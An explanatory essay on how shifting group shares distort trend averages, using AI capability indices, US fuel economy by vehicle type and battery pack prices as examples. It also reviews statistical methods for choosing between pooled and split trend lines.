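In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to a range of plausible values for each score, which is useful here because a few uncertain early scores strongly influence the slower slope. The rates of 14 and 6 points come from the old method, so later scores can't simply be added to the old lines.

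Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes how the new method treats perfect scores. The kind of formula used for the mathematics index predicts a score of 100% only for infinite ability, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Recent models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so the choice of replacement could raise or lower the most recent scores in the series, and with them the slope for reasoning models.

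Neither the change nor the criticism affects METR's time horizons or the separate mathematics index, where Epoch AI also found a speed-up. The case that progress became faster after 2023 does not depend on the new ECI scores, but refitting the lines to those scores may change the size of the difference between the two groups.

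## Vehicles and batteries: averages with known market shares

Nobody keeps a complete count of AI models, so the composition effects in their trends must partly be inferred. Carmakers, however, report every vehicle they produce for sale in the United States, so it is possible to calculate exactly how the mix of vehicles has affected average fuel economy. Battery price data fall between these cases. The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) publishes an annual average and prices for several market segments, but its public summaries don't give each segment's weight in the average.

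### Splitting a change in an average

An average over groups is the sum of each group's share times its level. Suppose a group's share goes from s₀ to s₁ and its level from y₀ to y₁. Its contribution to the average then changes by

s₁y₁ − s₀y₀ = ½(s₀ + s₁)(y₁ − y₀) + ½(y₀ + y₁)(s₁ − s₀)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms s₀y₁ and s₁y₀ cancel. Adding up all the groups gives

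change in average = Σ(mean share × change in level) + Σ(mean level × change in share)

The first sum is the change within groups, the second is the composition effect, and together they equal the total change in the average. The regression formula for a pooled slope needs a date for every system, whereas this one needs only each group's share and level at two dates.

Because shares add up to 100%, their changes add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every group's mean level leaves the second sum unchanged. One group's mean level can therefore serve as the baseline for the others, making it clear which shifts in share mattered most.

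Fuel economy has to be converted from miles per gallon to gallons per mile before averaging. Over 100 miles, a 20-mpg car uses 5 gallons and a 40-mpg car uses 2.5. Together they travel 200 miles on 7.5 gallons, which is 26.7 mpg, while the simple average of their ratings is 30. A simple average of gallons per mile is correct when each vehicle drives the same distance.

### From sedans to SUVs

The US Environmental Protection Agency has collected data on new vehicles since model year 1975. Its latest *Automotive Trends Report* (EPA, 2026) divides them into five types. It counts most two-wheel-drive SUVs under 6,000 pounds as cars and most other SUVs as trucks. For electric vehicles, it converts electricity use into the equivalent amount of gasoline.

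| Type | Share, 1975 | Share, 2024 | Mpg, 1975 | Mpg, 2024 | Gallons per 100 miles, 1975 | Gallons per 100 miles, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan or wagon | 80.6% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 33.5 | 7.41 | 2.99 |
| Car SUV | 0.1% | 10.6% | 11.1 | 39.2 | 9.01 | 2.55 |
| Truck SUV | 1.7% | 49.6% | 11.0 | 25.7 | 9.09 | 3.89 |
| Minivan or van | 4.5% | 2.0% | 11.1 | 26.1 | 9.01 | 3.83 |
| Pickup | 13.1% | 14.1% | 11.9 | 20.5 | 8.40 | 4.88 |
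| All | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 27.2 | 7.64 | 3.67 |

Average fuel use fell by 3.97 gallons per 100 miles. Improvements within vehicle types lowered it by 4.63 gallons, and the changing mix added back 0.67 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The move away from sedans thus offset about 14% of the gain within types.

Almost all of that came from truck SUVs. With sedans as the baseline, their rising share added 0.62 gallons per 100 miles, while car SUVs added 0.06 and pickups 0.01. Pickups use the most fuel of any type, but their share was only one percentage point higher in 2024 than in 1975.

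The 14% figure depends on averaging each type's fuel use in 1975 and 2024. At 1975 fuel use, the same change in shares would have added 0.94 gallons, because SUVs then used much more fuel than sedans. At 2024 fuel use, it adds 0.39 gallons. The formula averages these two results. The 0.39 gallons means that if each type had its 2024 fuel economy but the 1975 shares had returned, the average new vehicle would get 30.4 mpg instead of 27.2.

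Even when the underlying data are complete, the size of a composition effect also depends on the choice of groups. With only two groups, cars and trucks, the effect falls from 0.67 to 0.57 gallons, because shifts in market share inside each class then count as changes within a group.

The effect was also uneven over time.

| Model years | Within types | Change in mix | Total, gallons per 100 miles |
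|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 to 1985 | −3.04 | +0.09 | −2.95 |
| 1985 to 2005 | −0.01 | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| 2005 to 2024 | −1.68 | +0.32 | −1.36 |

The three mix effects add up to 0.76 rather than 0.67, because each period uses its own mean levels.

Between 1985 and 2005, average fuel economy fell from 21.3 to 19.9 mpg, and the changing mix of vehicle types accounts for the whole decline. Four of the five types improved a little, while pickups fell from 18.2 to 15.8 mpg. Weighted by market share, these changes cancelled out. A line fitted to the fleet average would suggest that vehicles were becoming less efficient, even though fuel economy within types did not change on average.

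Even the standstill is a misleading measure of engineering. Over the same twenty years, average horsepower rose from 114 to 209 and average weight rose by nearly a quarter. Engines had improved a great deal, but manufacturers used the improvement to make vehicles faster and heavier. Fuel economy by type therefore reflects changes in what manufacturers chose to sell within each type.

### A lower average with no type worse off

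The fleet average has dropped once while every type held steady or improved. It happened between model years 2013 and 2014.

| Type | Share, 2013 | Share, 2014 | Mpg, 2013 | Mpg, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan or wagon | 54.1% | 49.2% | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Car SUV | 10.0% | 10.1% | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| Truck SUV | 21.8% | 23.9% | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Minivan or van | 3.8% | 4.3% | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Pickup | 10.4% | 12.4% | 17.5 | 18.0 |
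| All | | | 24.2 | 24.1 |

Improvements within vehicle types cut fuel use by about 0.06 gallons per 100 miles, but sedans lost almost five percentage points of market share in a single year, which added 0.07 to 0.08 gallons. This meets Blyth's definition of Simpson's paradox, which allows ties within groups. But the example is fragile, because the average moved by only 0.1 mpg and rounding could hide a tiny decline in sedan fuel economy.

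EPA's table of fuel economy by type covers every fifth model year before 2010 and every model year from 2010 on. The fleet average fell in two other years after 2010, but in both years at least one type also got worse. The earlier five-year figures contain no full reversal either. The average did not change from 2017 to 2019 or from 2020 to 2021, although all five types improved in both periods. Truck SUVs gained 1.2 mpg in the first of those periods, which the average alone does not show.

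Vehicle size is a clearer example of a pooled figure that falls outside the range of its groups. From 2008 to 2024, average footprint (the area between the wheels) increased by 5.4%, while the increase within each vehicle type ranged from 3.3% for truck SUVs to 5.2% for minivans and vans. The overall average grew more than the average for any type because larger types gained market share.

### Electric vehicles inside the types

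Each of EPA's five vehicle types includes different kinds of vehicles. In 2024, 30% of car SUVs were battery-electric and another 3% were plug-in hybrids, which have both a rechargeable battery and a gasoline engine. Without these vehicles, car SUVs would have averaged 30.2 mpg instead of 39.2. The average for car SUVs also fell by 1.3 mpg that year, when battery-electric vehicles dropped from 10% to 7% of all vehicle production.

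Leaving out battery-electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids lowers the 2024 fleet average to 25.6 mpg, which means 0.23 more gallons per 100 miles. By this rough measure, about a seventh of the gain within vehicle types since 2005 came from a change in how vehicles are powered. That change is a composition effect in a forecast of gasoline engines, but not necessarily in a study of fuel demand, because switching to electric vehicles reduces fuel use just as a better engine does.

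The difference is larger for individual companies. BMW's average fuel economy rose by 2.8 mpg between 2019 and 2024, but it fell slightly over the same period when EPA excluded battery-electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids. Excluding them also turned an improvement into a decline for six other manufacturers. With all vehicles included, Tesla was the only one of the 14 largest manufacturers whose average fell. EPA attributes this to Tesla's growing production of car SUVs, which travel fewer miles on the same energy than its sedans do.

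### What the average battery price contains

BNEF's average covers packs for electric vehicles and stationary storage, the large batteries that serve power grids and data centres. It weights each pack by capacity and uses constant dollars, according to 钛媒体's *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%* (2026). The 2026 average was $117 per kilowatt-hour, 5% more than a year earlier. The table uses the prices in Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), which calculated most of the 2025 figures from the reported changes.

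| Packs | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $111 | $117 | +5% |
| Electric cars | $102 | $104 | +2% |
| Stationary storage | $72 | $89 | +23% |
| China | $86 | $88 | +2% |
| India | $117 | $121 | +3% |
| Europe | $135 | $130 | −4% |
| North America | $125 | $145 | +16% |

The 2025 survey had originally put that year's average at $108. The difference is inflation.

The overall average is higher than the price for either of the two main uses, so more expensive packs must have considerable weight in it. Some of these may be packs for buses and commercial vehicles, which cost $207 outside China and $107 inside it, according to IT之家's *BNEF：2026 年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026). But even if every other pack cost as much as a car pack, the $207 packs would need a weight of 13% to bring the average to $117. Trucks took only about 8% of electric vehicle batteries in 2025, according to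 International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited in Wissen Research's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Set for Strong Growth* (2026), and some of those trucks were in China. Either the survey includes other expensive packs, or its weights differ from the shares of world demand.

### How much came from cheaper chemistry

The shift from nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) batteries to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains neither nickel nor cobalt, is the one most likely to have lowered the average. In the 2025 survey, LFP packs cost $81 per kilowatt-hour and NMC packs $128 (Révolution Énergétique, *Les batteries au lithium n'ont jamais été aussi peu chères*, 2026). BloombergNEF (2025) also cites the preference for LFP as one reason for China's low prices, so regional price gaps partly reflect chemistry.

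The formula gives a rough estimate for electric vehicles from 2024 to 2025. LFP prices fell from $97 to $81, according to The Straits Times' *Batteries come into focus in this electricity and energy roller-coaster*. NMC prices fell by less than 5%, and LFP's share rose from nearly half to more than 55%, according to IEA figures. Suppose NMC fell by 3%, from $132, and LFP's share rose from 49% to 55%. The average then drops by $12.70, with $10.20 due to lower prices within each chemistry and $2.50 due to the shift between them. On these assumptions, the shift accounts for about a fifth of the decline. If LFP had gained ten points instead of six, the shift would have contributed about $4.

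This estimate does not apply to the headline average. LFP also made up more than 90% of stationary storage, so the IEA shares imply that about 60% of all these batteries were LFP. With LFP at $81 and the rest at $128, the average would be about $100. An average of $108, the BNEF figure, would require an LFP share of only 43%. The published prices and shares evidently cover different sets of batteries, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the headline decline came from the shift to LFP.

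They do limit how large that part could be over the long run. Pack prices in 2026 were 92% below their 2010 level after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That is a 12.5-fold fall, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. NMC cost 1.6 times as much as LFP in 2025, so a complete switch from NMC to LFP at that gap would lower the average by 0.2 orders of magnitude, less than a fifth of the total fall. Shifts between regions and uses could lower it further, but each of those gaps is also small compared with a 12.5-fold fall. Unless the gaps were once much wider, most of the long decline must have happened within groups.

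Shifts in regional demand can matter more over a single year than over a longer period, because the annual price change is small and the price gaps between regions have been changing. In 2023, BloombergNEF found that battery packs cost 11% more in the United States than in China, and 20% more in Europe. By 2026, packs cost 65% more in North America than in China. If ten percentage points of demand had moved from China to North America, the average price would have risen by about $1.40 at 2023 prices and $5.70 at 2026 prices. The $5.70 rise is nearly as large as the whole increase in the average in 2026.

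The price of batteries for stationary storage has gone from above the overall average to below it. It fell by 45% in 2025, to $70, which made storage the cheapest use for the first time, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. That implies a price of about $127 in 2024, when the overall average was about $117 in the same dollars. Growth in storage's share would therefore have raised the average in 2024 but lowered it in 2025. Car SUVs similarly used more fuel than sedans until 2021 but have used less since 2022.

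### Projecting the shares

A forecast of an average needs two sets of projections:

future average = Σ(future share × future level)

Extending the average's past trend assumes that the mix will keep changing as it did before, which can't continue indefinitely because no share can fall below zero. Sedans and wagons lost 2.2 percentage points of US production a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, none would be left after about eleven more years. If truck SUVs replaced all of them and each type's fuel economy stayed at its 2024 level, the fleet average would drop from 27.2 to 25.7 mpg, and that shift could not lower it any further.

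Some shifts in market share are nearly complete. Portable electronics accounted for nearly half of world battery demand in 2015 and less than 5% in 2025, according to the IEA, so their share can fall by less than five more points. LFP has more share left to gain in electric vehicles. At the 2025 price gap, switching the remaining 45% of batteries from NMC to LFP would lower the average price by about $21, a one-time reduction. Demand for long range could stop the shift well before then, since NMC stores more energy for its weight.

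Forecasting a group's market share requires growth forecasts for the other groups as well. Down To Earth's *Global energy storage additions to reach 1,500 GWh by 2035* reports that InfoLink, a consulting firm, expects annual additions of energy storage to rise from about 315 gigawatt-hours in 2025 to almost 1,500 in 2035. If demand for vehicle batteries also grew nearly fivefold, storage's share would stay the same and its growth would have no composition effect.

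Shares and prices can also affect each other. At the end of 2025, BNEF expected an average price of $105 in 2026, with the spread of LFP partly offsetting the effect of expensive metals. The actual average was $117, or about $114 in 2025 dollars. Storage demand in China exceeded expectations and tightened the supply of LFP cells, and the price of LFP packs rose to $88. A projection that raised LFP's share but kept its price fixed would have left out this increase.

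A forecast can also be wrong when it projects the shares well but misjudges prices within the groups. In 2020 BNEF predicted an average of $101 by 2023, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. Material and component costs then rose sharply, and the 2023 average was $139. The $38 error is almost as large as the 2025 price gap between LFP and NMC, so misjudged chemistry shares could have explained it only if BNEF had expected nearly every battery to switch chemistry.

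## Methods for deciding whether to pool or split

Most technology datasets contain a few dozen systems with uncertain labels, so an analyst has to decide how much to let the trend lines differ between groups. The options range from one line for all systems to a separate line for each group. The best choice depends on the amount of data, how the groups arose and what the analyst wants to know.

### Parallel lines, then separate slopes

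The simplest correction gives each group its own level but keeps one slope for all:

y = a_g + b × t + error

Here a_g is the level of group g at date zero, b is the common slope and t is the date. The fit compares each system only with others in its own group, so changes in the groups' shares over time no longer affect the slope, even when the groups' levels differ. If two groups both grow at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, b is 0.3 even if the higher group's rising share lifts the pooled slope to 0.5.

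This model assumes that every group grows at the same rate. If the rates differ, b is only an average of them and can hide opposite trends. Alipourfard and colleagues found such a case on Stack Exchange when they studied how the chance that an asker accepts an answer depends on the time since the answerer's previous one. The chance rises with the time between answers within a session, but after breaks of more than 100 minutes it falls as the break gets longer. About 65% of the data come from the long breaks, so a model with one shared slope showed only the decline.

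Adding an interaction between group and time lets the slopes differ:

y = a_g + (b + c_g) × t + error

The term c_g is the difference between the slope of group g and that of a reference group. For two groups with slopes b₁ and b₂ and standard errors s₁ and s₂, the test of equal slopes is

z = (b₁ − b₂) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂²)

If the true slopes are equal, z falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. With G groups and n systems, the analyst compares the sum of squared errors from parallel lines, R₁, with that from separate lines, R₂:

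F = [(R₁ − R₂) ÷ (G − 1)] ÷ [R₂ ÷ (n − 2G)]

A large F means that separate slopes reduce the errors by more than chance would explain.

The two-group test can be applied to the 2022 study of training compute. From 2016 to 2022, compute grew 0.61 OOM a year for regular-scale models and 0.34 for large-scale ones, and the published ranges imply standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.08. This gives a z of about 2.2. If the slopes were equal, a difference at least this large would occur in about one sample in 40. Two slopes can differ significantly even when their 95% ranges touch, as they do here. But the test assumes that the analyst formed the groups without using y, and the 2022 study sorted models by compute, so the result may overstate the evidence for a difference.

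A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the slopes are equal, because small groups have very uncertain slopes. If n systems are spread evenly over T years and scatter around their line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

s = σ × √12 ÷ (T × √n)

For ten systems over four years with a scatter of 0.5 OOM, s is 0.14. If the true slopes of two such groups differed by 0.2 OOM a year, the test would detect the difference less than a fifth of the time. The formula also counts several versions of one model as separate systems, although they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

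### Fitting the upper edge

An analyst who cares only about leading systems may not need named groups. Quantile regression fits a line that a chosen fraction q of the systems should fall below. Instead of squared distances, it minimizes the "pinball loss":

cost = q × (distance above the line) or (1 − q) × (distance below the line)

With q = 0.98, the fit penalizes a point above the line 49 times as heavily as a point equally far below it. As a result, only about 2% of the points lie above the fitted line.

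*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses this method to find the best test scores that developers can reliably reach with a given amount of compute. Dividing the models into bins by compute and fitting a line to the best score in each bin would mix real changes in performance with other differences. The number of models per bin is uneven and changes over time, and some developers search harder for good settings or discard more weak runs. The paper reports that a quantile of about 0.98 gives a much smoother and more stable boundary.

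The same problem affects records over time. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 draws is 2.5 above it. If models have a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude, going from ten to 100 models a year would raise the yearly record by about 1.3 orders of magnitude without any progress, but would not change the 98th percentile.

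Quantile regression needs a large dataset, because in a set of 50 models, only about one lies above the 98% line. It also doesn't remove composition effects. Suppose a new group enters 2 OOM above the old one and its share rises by ten percentage points a year, with little scatter inside either group. The 90th percentile follows the old group for the first year, until the new group's share passes 10%, and then jumps by almost 2 OOM. The average makes the same shift gradually over ten years.

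### Groups without labels

If an analyst suspects that there are several groups but has no labels, a mixture of regressions can estimate the lines and the membership together. It treats each system as a draw from one of K lines:

density of y at date t = Σ πₖ × N(y; aₖ + bₖt, σₖ)

N is a bell curve centred on line k with standard deviation σₖ, and πₖ is the share of systems that belong to that line. The algorithm starts from a guess at the lines and calculates the probability that each system belongs to each one. It then refits every line using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the lines stop changing. A system halfway between two lines can count partly towards each, instead of being assigned to one by a threshold.

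The basic method assumes that each group's share stays constant, so it can't represent a mix that changes over time. The analyst can let πₖ vary with t, but then there are more quantities to estimate. The result can also depend on the starting guess, and a line can collapse onto a single point unless the analyst sets a minimum for σₖ. A more fundamental weakness is that the method assumes bell-shaped scatter around straight lines. If a single group has a long upper tail or a curved trend, two lines will often fit it better than one, so a good fit does not prove that there are two groups.

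Alipourfard and colleagues describe an example from Vaupel and Yashin of how hidden groups can create a trend. The share of released prisoners who return to prison declines with time since release, which suggests that people reform as they get older. Suppose instead that half of them never reoffend and the other half have a constant 40% chance of returning each year. Among those still free, the yearly rate falls from 20% to 15% and then to about 11%, because high-risk people leave the group. A single group whose members gradually reform could produce exactly the same figures, so only information about individuals could distinguish the two explanations.

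### Searching for reversals automatically

When a dataset has many labels, a program can test each one as a way to split the data. For every pair of variables, the algorithm by Alipourfard and colleagues fits the overall trend in an outcome against one variable, then bins the data by the other and fits a trend in each bin. It records each slope as +1 or −1, or as 0 if the slope is not statistically significant. It then averages these values across the bins and flags the pair if the sign of the average differs from that of the overall trend.

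The researchers applied the algorithm to Stack Exchange data covering 9.6 million questions. Eleven variables gave 110 possible pairs, of which the algorithm flagged seven. In the combined data, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted, but among sessions of the same length they were less likely to be. The combined rate rises because short sessions, which have lower acceptance rates, contribute answers only at the early positions.

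Alipourfard and colleagues showed that a pooled trend can reverse the trend within groups only if the groups' shares change over time and their levels differ. An analyst can check for both conditions by plotting each group's share and level before fitting any model.

The search considers only variables already in the dataset, and its results depend on bin size. Every bin counts equally toward the average sign, however few observations it contains. The rule for insignificant slopes suits millions of answers better than a few dozen AI models. If an analyst splits 40 models into eight bins, probably no bin will have a significant slope, and the program will flag a clear overall trend because the bins are small. The search, like Downey's, also misses pooled slopes that are too steep but have the right sign. Its results are best treated as suggestions for labels to investigate.

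### Partial pooling

The methods so far make the analyst choose between one slope and several. Partial pooling moves each group's slope towards the common slope, and moves uncertain slopes further:

estimate = w × group slope + (1 − w) × common slope

w = v² ÷ (v² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the group's slope and v is the assumed standard deviation of the true slopes across groups. The weight w is close to 1 when the group's own data are precise, and close to 0 when they are noisy or the groups are very similar.

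Suppose a group's fitted slope is 0.4 OOM a year with a standard error of 0.08, the common slope is 0.6 and the assumed spread is 0.1. Then w = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0064) = 0.61, and the estimate is 0.61 × 0.4 + 0.39 × 0.6 = 0.48. The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Assumed spread between groups (v) | Weight on the group's own slope | Estimate (OOM a year) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
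| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1,000x |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 520x |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 250x |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 140x |
| Very large | 1 | 0.40 | 100x |

Setting the spread of the group slopes, v, to zero pools the groups fully, and making it very large splits them completely. An analyst can estimate v² as the variance of the fitted group slopes minus the average of their squared standard errors. This works reasonably well with twenty groups. With two groups, the estimate depends on a single difference between slopes, so it is better to report the result for several values of v.

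The common slope should be an average of the slopes within groups. The pooled slope may contain a composition effect, and moving each group's estimated slope towards it would reintroduce that effect.

Partial pooling also assumes that the analyst has no reason to expect one group to improve faster or slower than the others. If one group were a new technology and the rest were old ones, pooling would wrongly lower the new technology's estimated rate of improvement. Pooling also corrects only for noise, not bias. If a selection rule has flattened a group's line, the standard error does not include that bias, so a precise but biased slope receives too much weight.

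### Why the numbers cannot decide

None of these methods can establish whether the pooled or the separate figures answer the question, because different causes can produce identical data. Pearl (2013) demonstrates this in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* with four causal diagrams. They link a treatment, an outcome and a third variable in different ways, but all four can generate the same datasets. The separate figures give the true effect of the treatment under two of the diagrams, and the pooled figures give it under the other two.

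Under Pearl's back-door criterion, the analyst should use separate figures for each group, rather than the pooled figure, if two conditions hold. The treatment must not affect the variable that defines the groups, and splitting by that variable must block every path that connects treatment and outcome through a cause of the treatment.

Assuming that sex is the only thing that influenced both treatment and survival, Simpson's medical trial meets the rule, because the treatment cannot change a patient's sex. Applying each sex's survival rates to the trial's 20 men and 32 women gives 51% survival if everyone receives the treatment and 47% if nobody does. Splitting is therefore correct. The combined table shows 50% survival either way, so using it would miss a benefit of about four percentage points.

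The same numbers could instead describe patients who had low and high blood pressure after treatment, in place of men and women. Only 13 of the 40 treated patients would then be in the low-pressure group, where survival is better, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated patients. If the patients were otherwise comparable, the treatment raised some patients' blood pressure, and this harm cancelled its other benefits. The total effect is then zero, as the combined table indicates. Splitting by blood pressure removes the harm from the comparison and makes a useless treatment look helpful.

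Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, make the causal structure of Simpson's example explicit and reach a similar conclusion, that the paradox disappears when knowledge of the subject guides the analysis. Splitting the data further cannot replace that knowledge. Pearl constructs a case with five extra variables in which adjusting for each additional variable reverses the association again.

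The back-door criterion concerns the effects of an action, and nobody can assign a launch date to a technology as a doctor assigns a treatment. Applying it to trend lines is therefore partly an analogy, but it still identifies misleading splits. For example, splitting by chip model hides the progress that comes from replacing old chips with new ones, just as splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment hides the benefit of a drug that works by lowering it.

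Splitting AI models by test score is even riskier. A model's score depends on both its training compute and its date, because later models use better algorithms. Within a narrow band of scores, later models tend to need less compute, so a line fitted to compute over time slopes downward, even though training compute for AI models in general has risen about fourfold a year. These downward trends are unsuitable for forecasting the size of training runs, but they are needed to measure how quickly the compute required for a fixed capability falls, and catch-up estimates of algorithmic efficiency use them.

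### The forecasting case for pooling

Economists face a similar choice when they decide whether to model an aggregate (a total or an average, such as a price index) or its components (firms, industries or types of goods). They have argued over it since at least 1960, when Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches published "Is aggregation necessarily bad?" According to Zellner (2009), they reported two cases in which an equation for the total explained more than the equations for its components. This contradicted the profession's general belief in detailed data, and Zellner wrote *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* to explain how the result could arise.

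Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, worked out one reason, which builds on what Grunfeld and Griliches called synchronization. Suppose N similar units respond in the same way to an explanatory variable and have independent errors. If r is the average correlation of that variable between units, adding up the units reduces the variance of the estimated coefficient, compared with using one unit, by a factor of

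1 + (N − 1) × r

With 20 units and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the standard error is about a third as large. If the correlation is zero, aggregation brings no gain. In a trend line, the explanatory variable is the date, which is the same for every unit, so the correlation is 1 and the gain is largest, provided that the groups share a slope and the mix stays constant.

Welsch and Kuh compared totals with a small sample of the underlying data. They cautioned that aggregation has little appeal when nearly all of that data is available, and that the gain from aggregating shrinks if a few large units dominate or the units respond differently from one another. *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969) argued for using disaggregated data even when the components behave differently.

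When variables are measured with error, a pooled fit can also be more reliable than separate fits. In *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, Pakes (1979) examined why research spending seemed to have different determinants between US manufacturing industries than within them, although the industries responded similarly. He noted that measurement errors could produce the same pattern. In a plot of test scores against estimated compute, if compute varies by 0.5 OOM within a group and the estimates have errors of 0.3 OOM, the fitted slope is 74% of the true one. Across all groups, where compute varies by 1.3 OOM, it is 95%. The slopes within groups would look too flat even if every group followed the same line. Launch dates are nearly exact, so trends over time mostly avoid this problem.

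For forecasting a total, Grunfeld and Griliches proposed comparing the errors of the equation for the total with the summed errors of the component equations. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended this criterion to components with correlated errors. The correlation can matter more than the accuracy of each component. If ten component forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their sum has a standard deviation of 3.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cancel less and the standard deviation rises to 7.4.

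In *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, Hendry and Hubrich (2006) compared three ways to forecast euro-area inflation, using monthly prices from 1992 to 2001 divided into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. The methods were forecasting the total from its own past, forecasting each component and adding up the results, and forecasting the total from the past of both the total and the components. One month ahead, the third method did slightly better than the others when a selection procedure chose the variables. Twelve months ahead, a simple model of the total alone was the most accurate. Hubrich had earlier found that shocks pushed several components in the same direction, so their forecast errors did not cancel.

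Information about components can't make a forecast worse if the forecaster knows the true process, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, shows that the theoretical advantage extends to aggregates whose weights change, such as European unemployment, but warns that estimation errors can reverse it.

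These results are not a reason to ignore the groups. Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, recommended the third method, with few enough component variables to keep estimation errors small. The 2010 working paper of the same title reports that this improved forecasts of US inflation both before and after 1984. According to Central Banking's *Fed paper finds ways to boost forecast performance*, a later Federal Reserve paper by Fulton and Hubrich found that adding up component forecasts could be more accurate than forecasting US inflation directly, although simple models remained hard to beat. For a technology trend, the equivalent of the third method is to fit one line to the total and add an important group's changing share as an extra variable.

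### How many systems a split needs

The choice between pooling and splitting is a choice between two kinds of error. A separate slope is right on average but has a standard error of s. A common slope has much less noise but misses the group's true slope by some amount δ. If the noise in the common slope is small enough to ignore, splitting gives the smaller expected squared error only when δ is larger than s. Combining this with the earlier formula for s gives the number of systems a group needs:

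n > 12σ² ÷ (T² × δ²)

The table shows the minimum for a group whose true slope differs from the common one by 0.1 OOM a year.

| Years of data | Scatter of 0.5 OOM | Scatter of 1.3 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 systems | 225 systems |
| 5 | 12 systems | 81 systems |
| 10 | 3 systems | 20 systems |

A difference of 0.2 needs only a quarter as many systems. Doubling the number of years has the same effect as quadrupling the number of systems. The smallest figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst already knows the scatter and that the trend stays straight for ten years.

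In the partial pooling example, the true slopes differ from the common slope by a root mean square of 0.1 OOM a year, and each separately fitted slope has a standard error of 0.08. The typical error is therefore 0.10 with pooling and 0.08 with splitting. Partial pooling reduces it to 0.062 if the assumed spread is correct.

Splitting the data into more groups adds quantities to estimate. Twenty separate straight lines have 40 levels and slopes to estimate, while twenty parallel lines have 21 because they share one slope. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows that the complexity of a set of separate models grows with the number of series, whereas the complexity of one shared model can stay the same. It treats partitions, in which several series share a model, as options between these two extremes.

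### Comparing the choices on later data

The most direct test is to forecast data that played no part in the fit. The analyst picks a cutoff date, fits each candidate to the systems released before it, and forecasts those that came out one, two or three years later. The next step is to move the cutoff forward and repeat. The usual score is the root mean square error of the logarithms:

RMSE = √(average of (actual y − forecast y)²)

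An RMSE of 0.3 OOM means that forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two. Hendry and Hubrich used this kind of test with growing samples. The best method differed between forecast horizons of one month and twelve months, so the test should use the same horizon as the real forecast. It should also use the same target, since a method that predicts the average system well may do badly on record holders. For an average over groups, the test should weight the groups by their forecast shares, because using the shares that actually occurred would give the split an unfair advantage.

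Forecasts in the test should use only information that was available at the cutoff, including the definition of the groups. If an analyst noticed a group only because of later systems, a forecast that uses it benefits from hindsight. Revised data can also introduce hindsight. For example, a test that uses Epoch AI's later compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero would not reproduce what a forecaster saw in 2018. Analysts who try many methods should also set aside the most recent data until they have chosen one, because the best result among many candidates will be partly due to luck.

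Small samples limit what such tests can establish. Suppose growth of 0.6 OOM a year is correct, a rival forecast uses 0.4, and individual systems scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM. The correct forecast will be closer to a single system only 58% of the time after one year, 73% after three years and 84% after five. It will be closer to the average of five independent systems 91% of the time after three years. The comparison of forecasts from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had one main target, so it is weak evidence for either slope.

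Forecasts from successive cutoffs overlap, so ten of them may contain little more information than two or three that don't overlap. Hendry and Hubrich did not test whether the differences in accuracy they found were statistically significant, because the available tests are unreliable in such short samples. When the errors are too close to tell apart, the analyst can average the pooled and split forecasts, or publish both and state which assumption about the groups leads to each.
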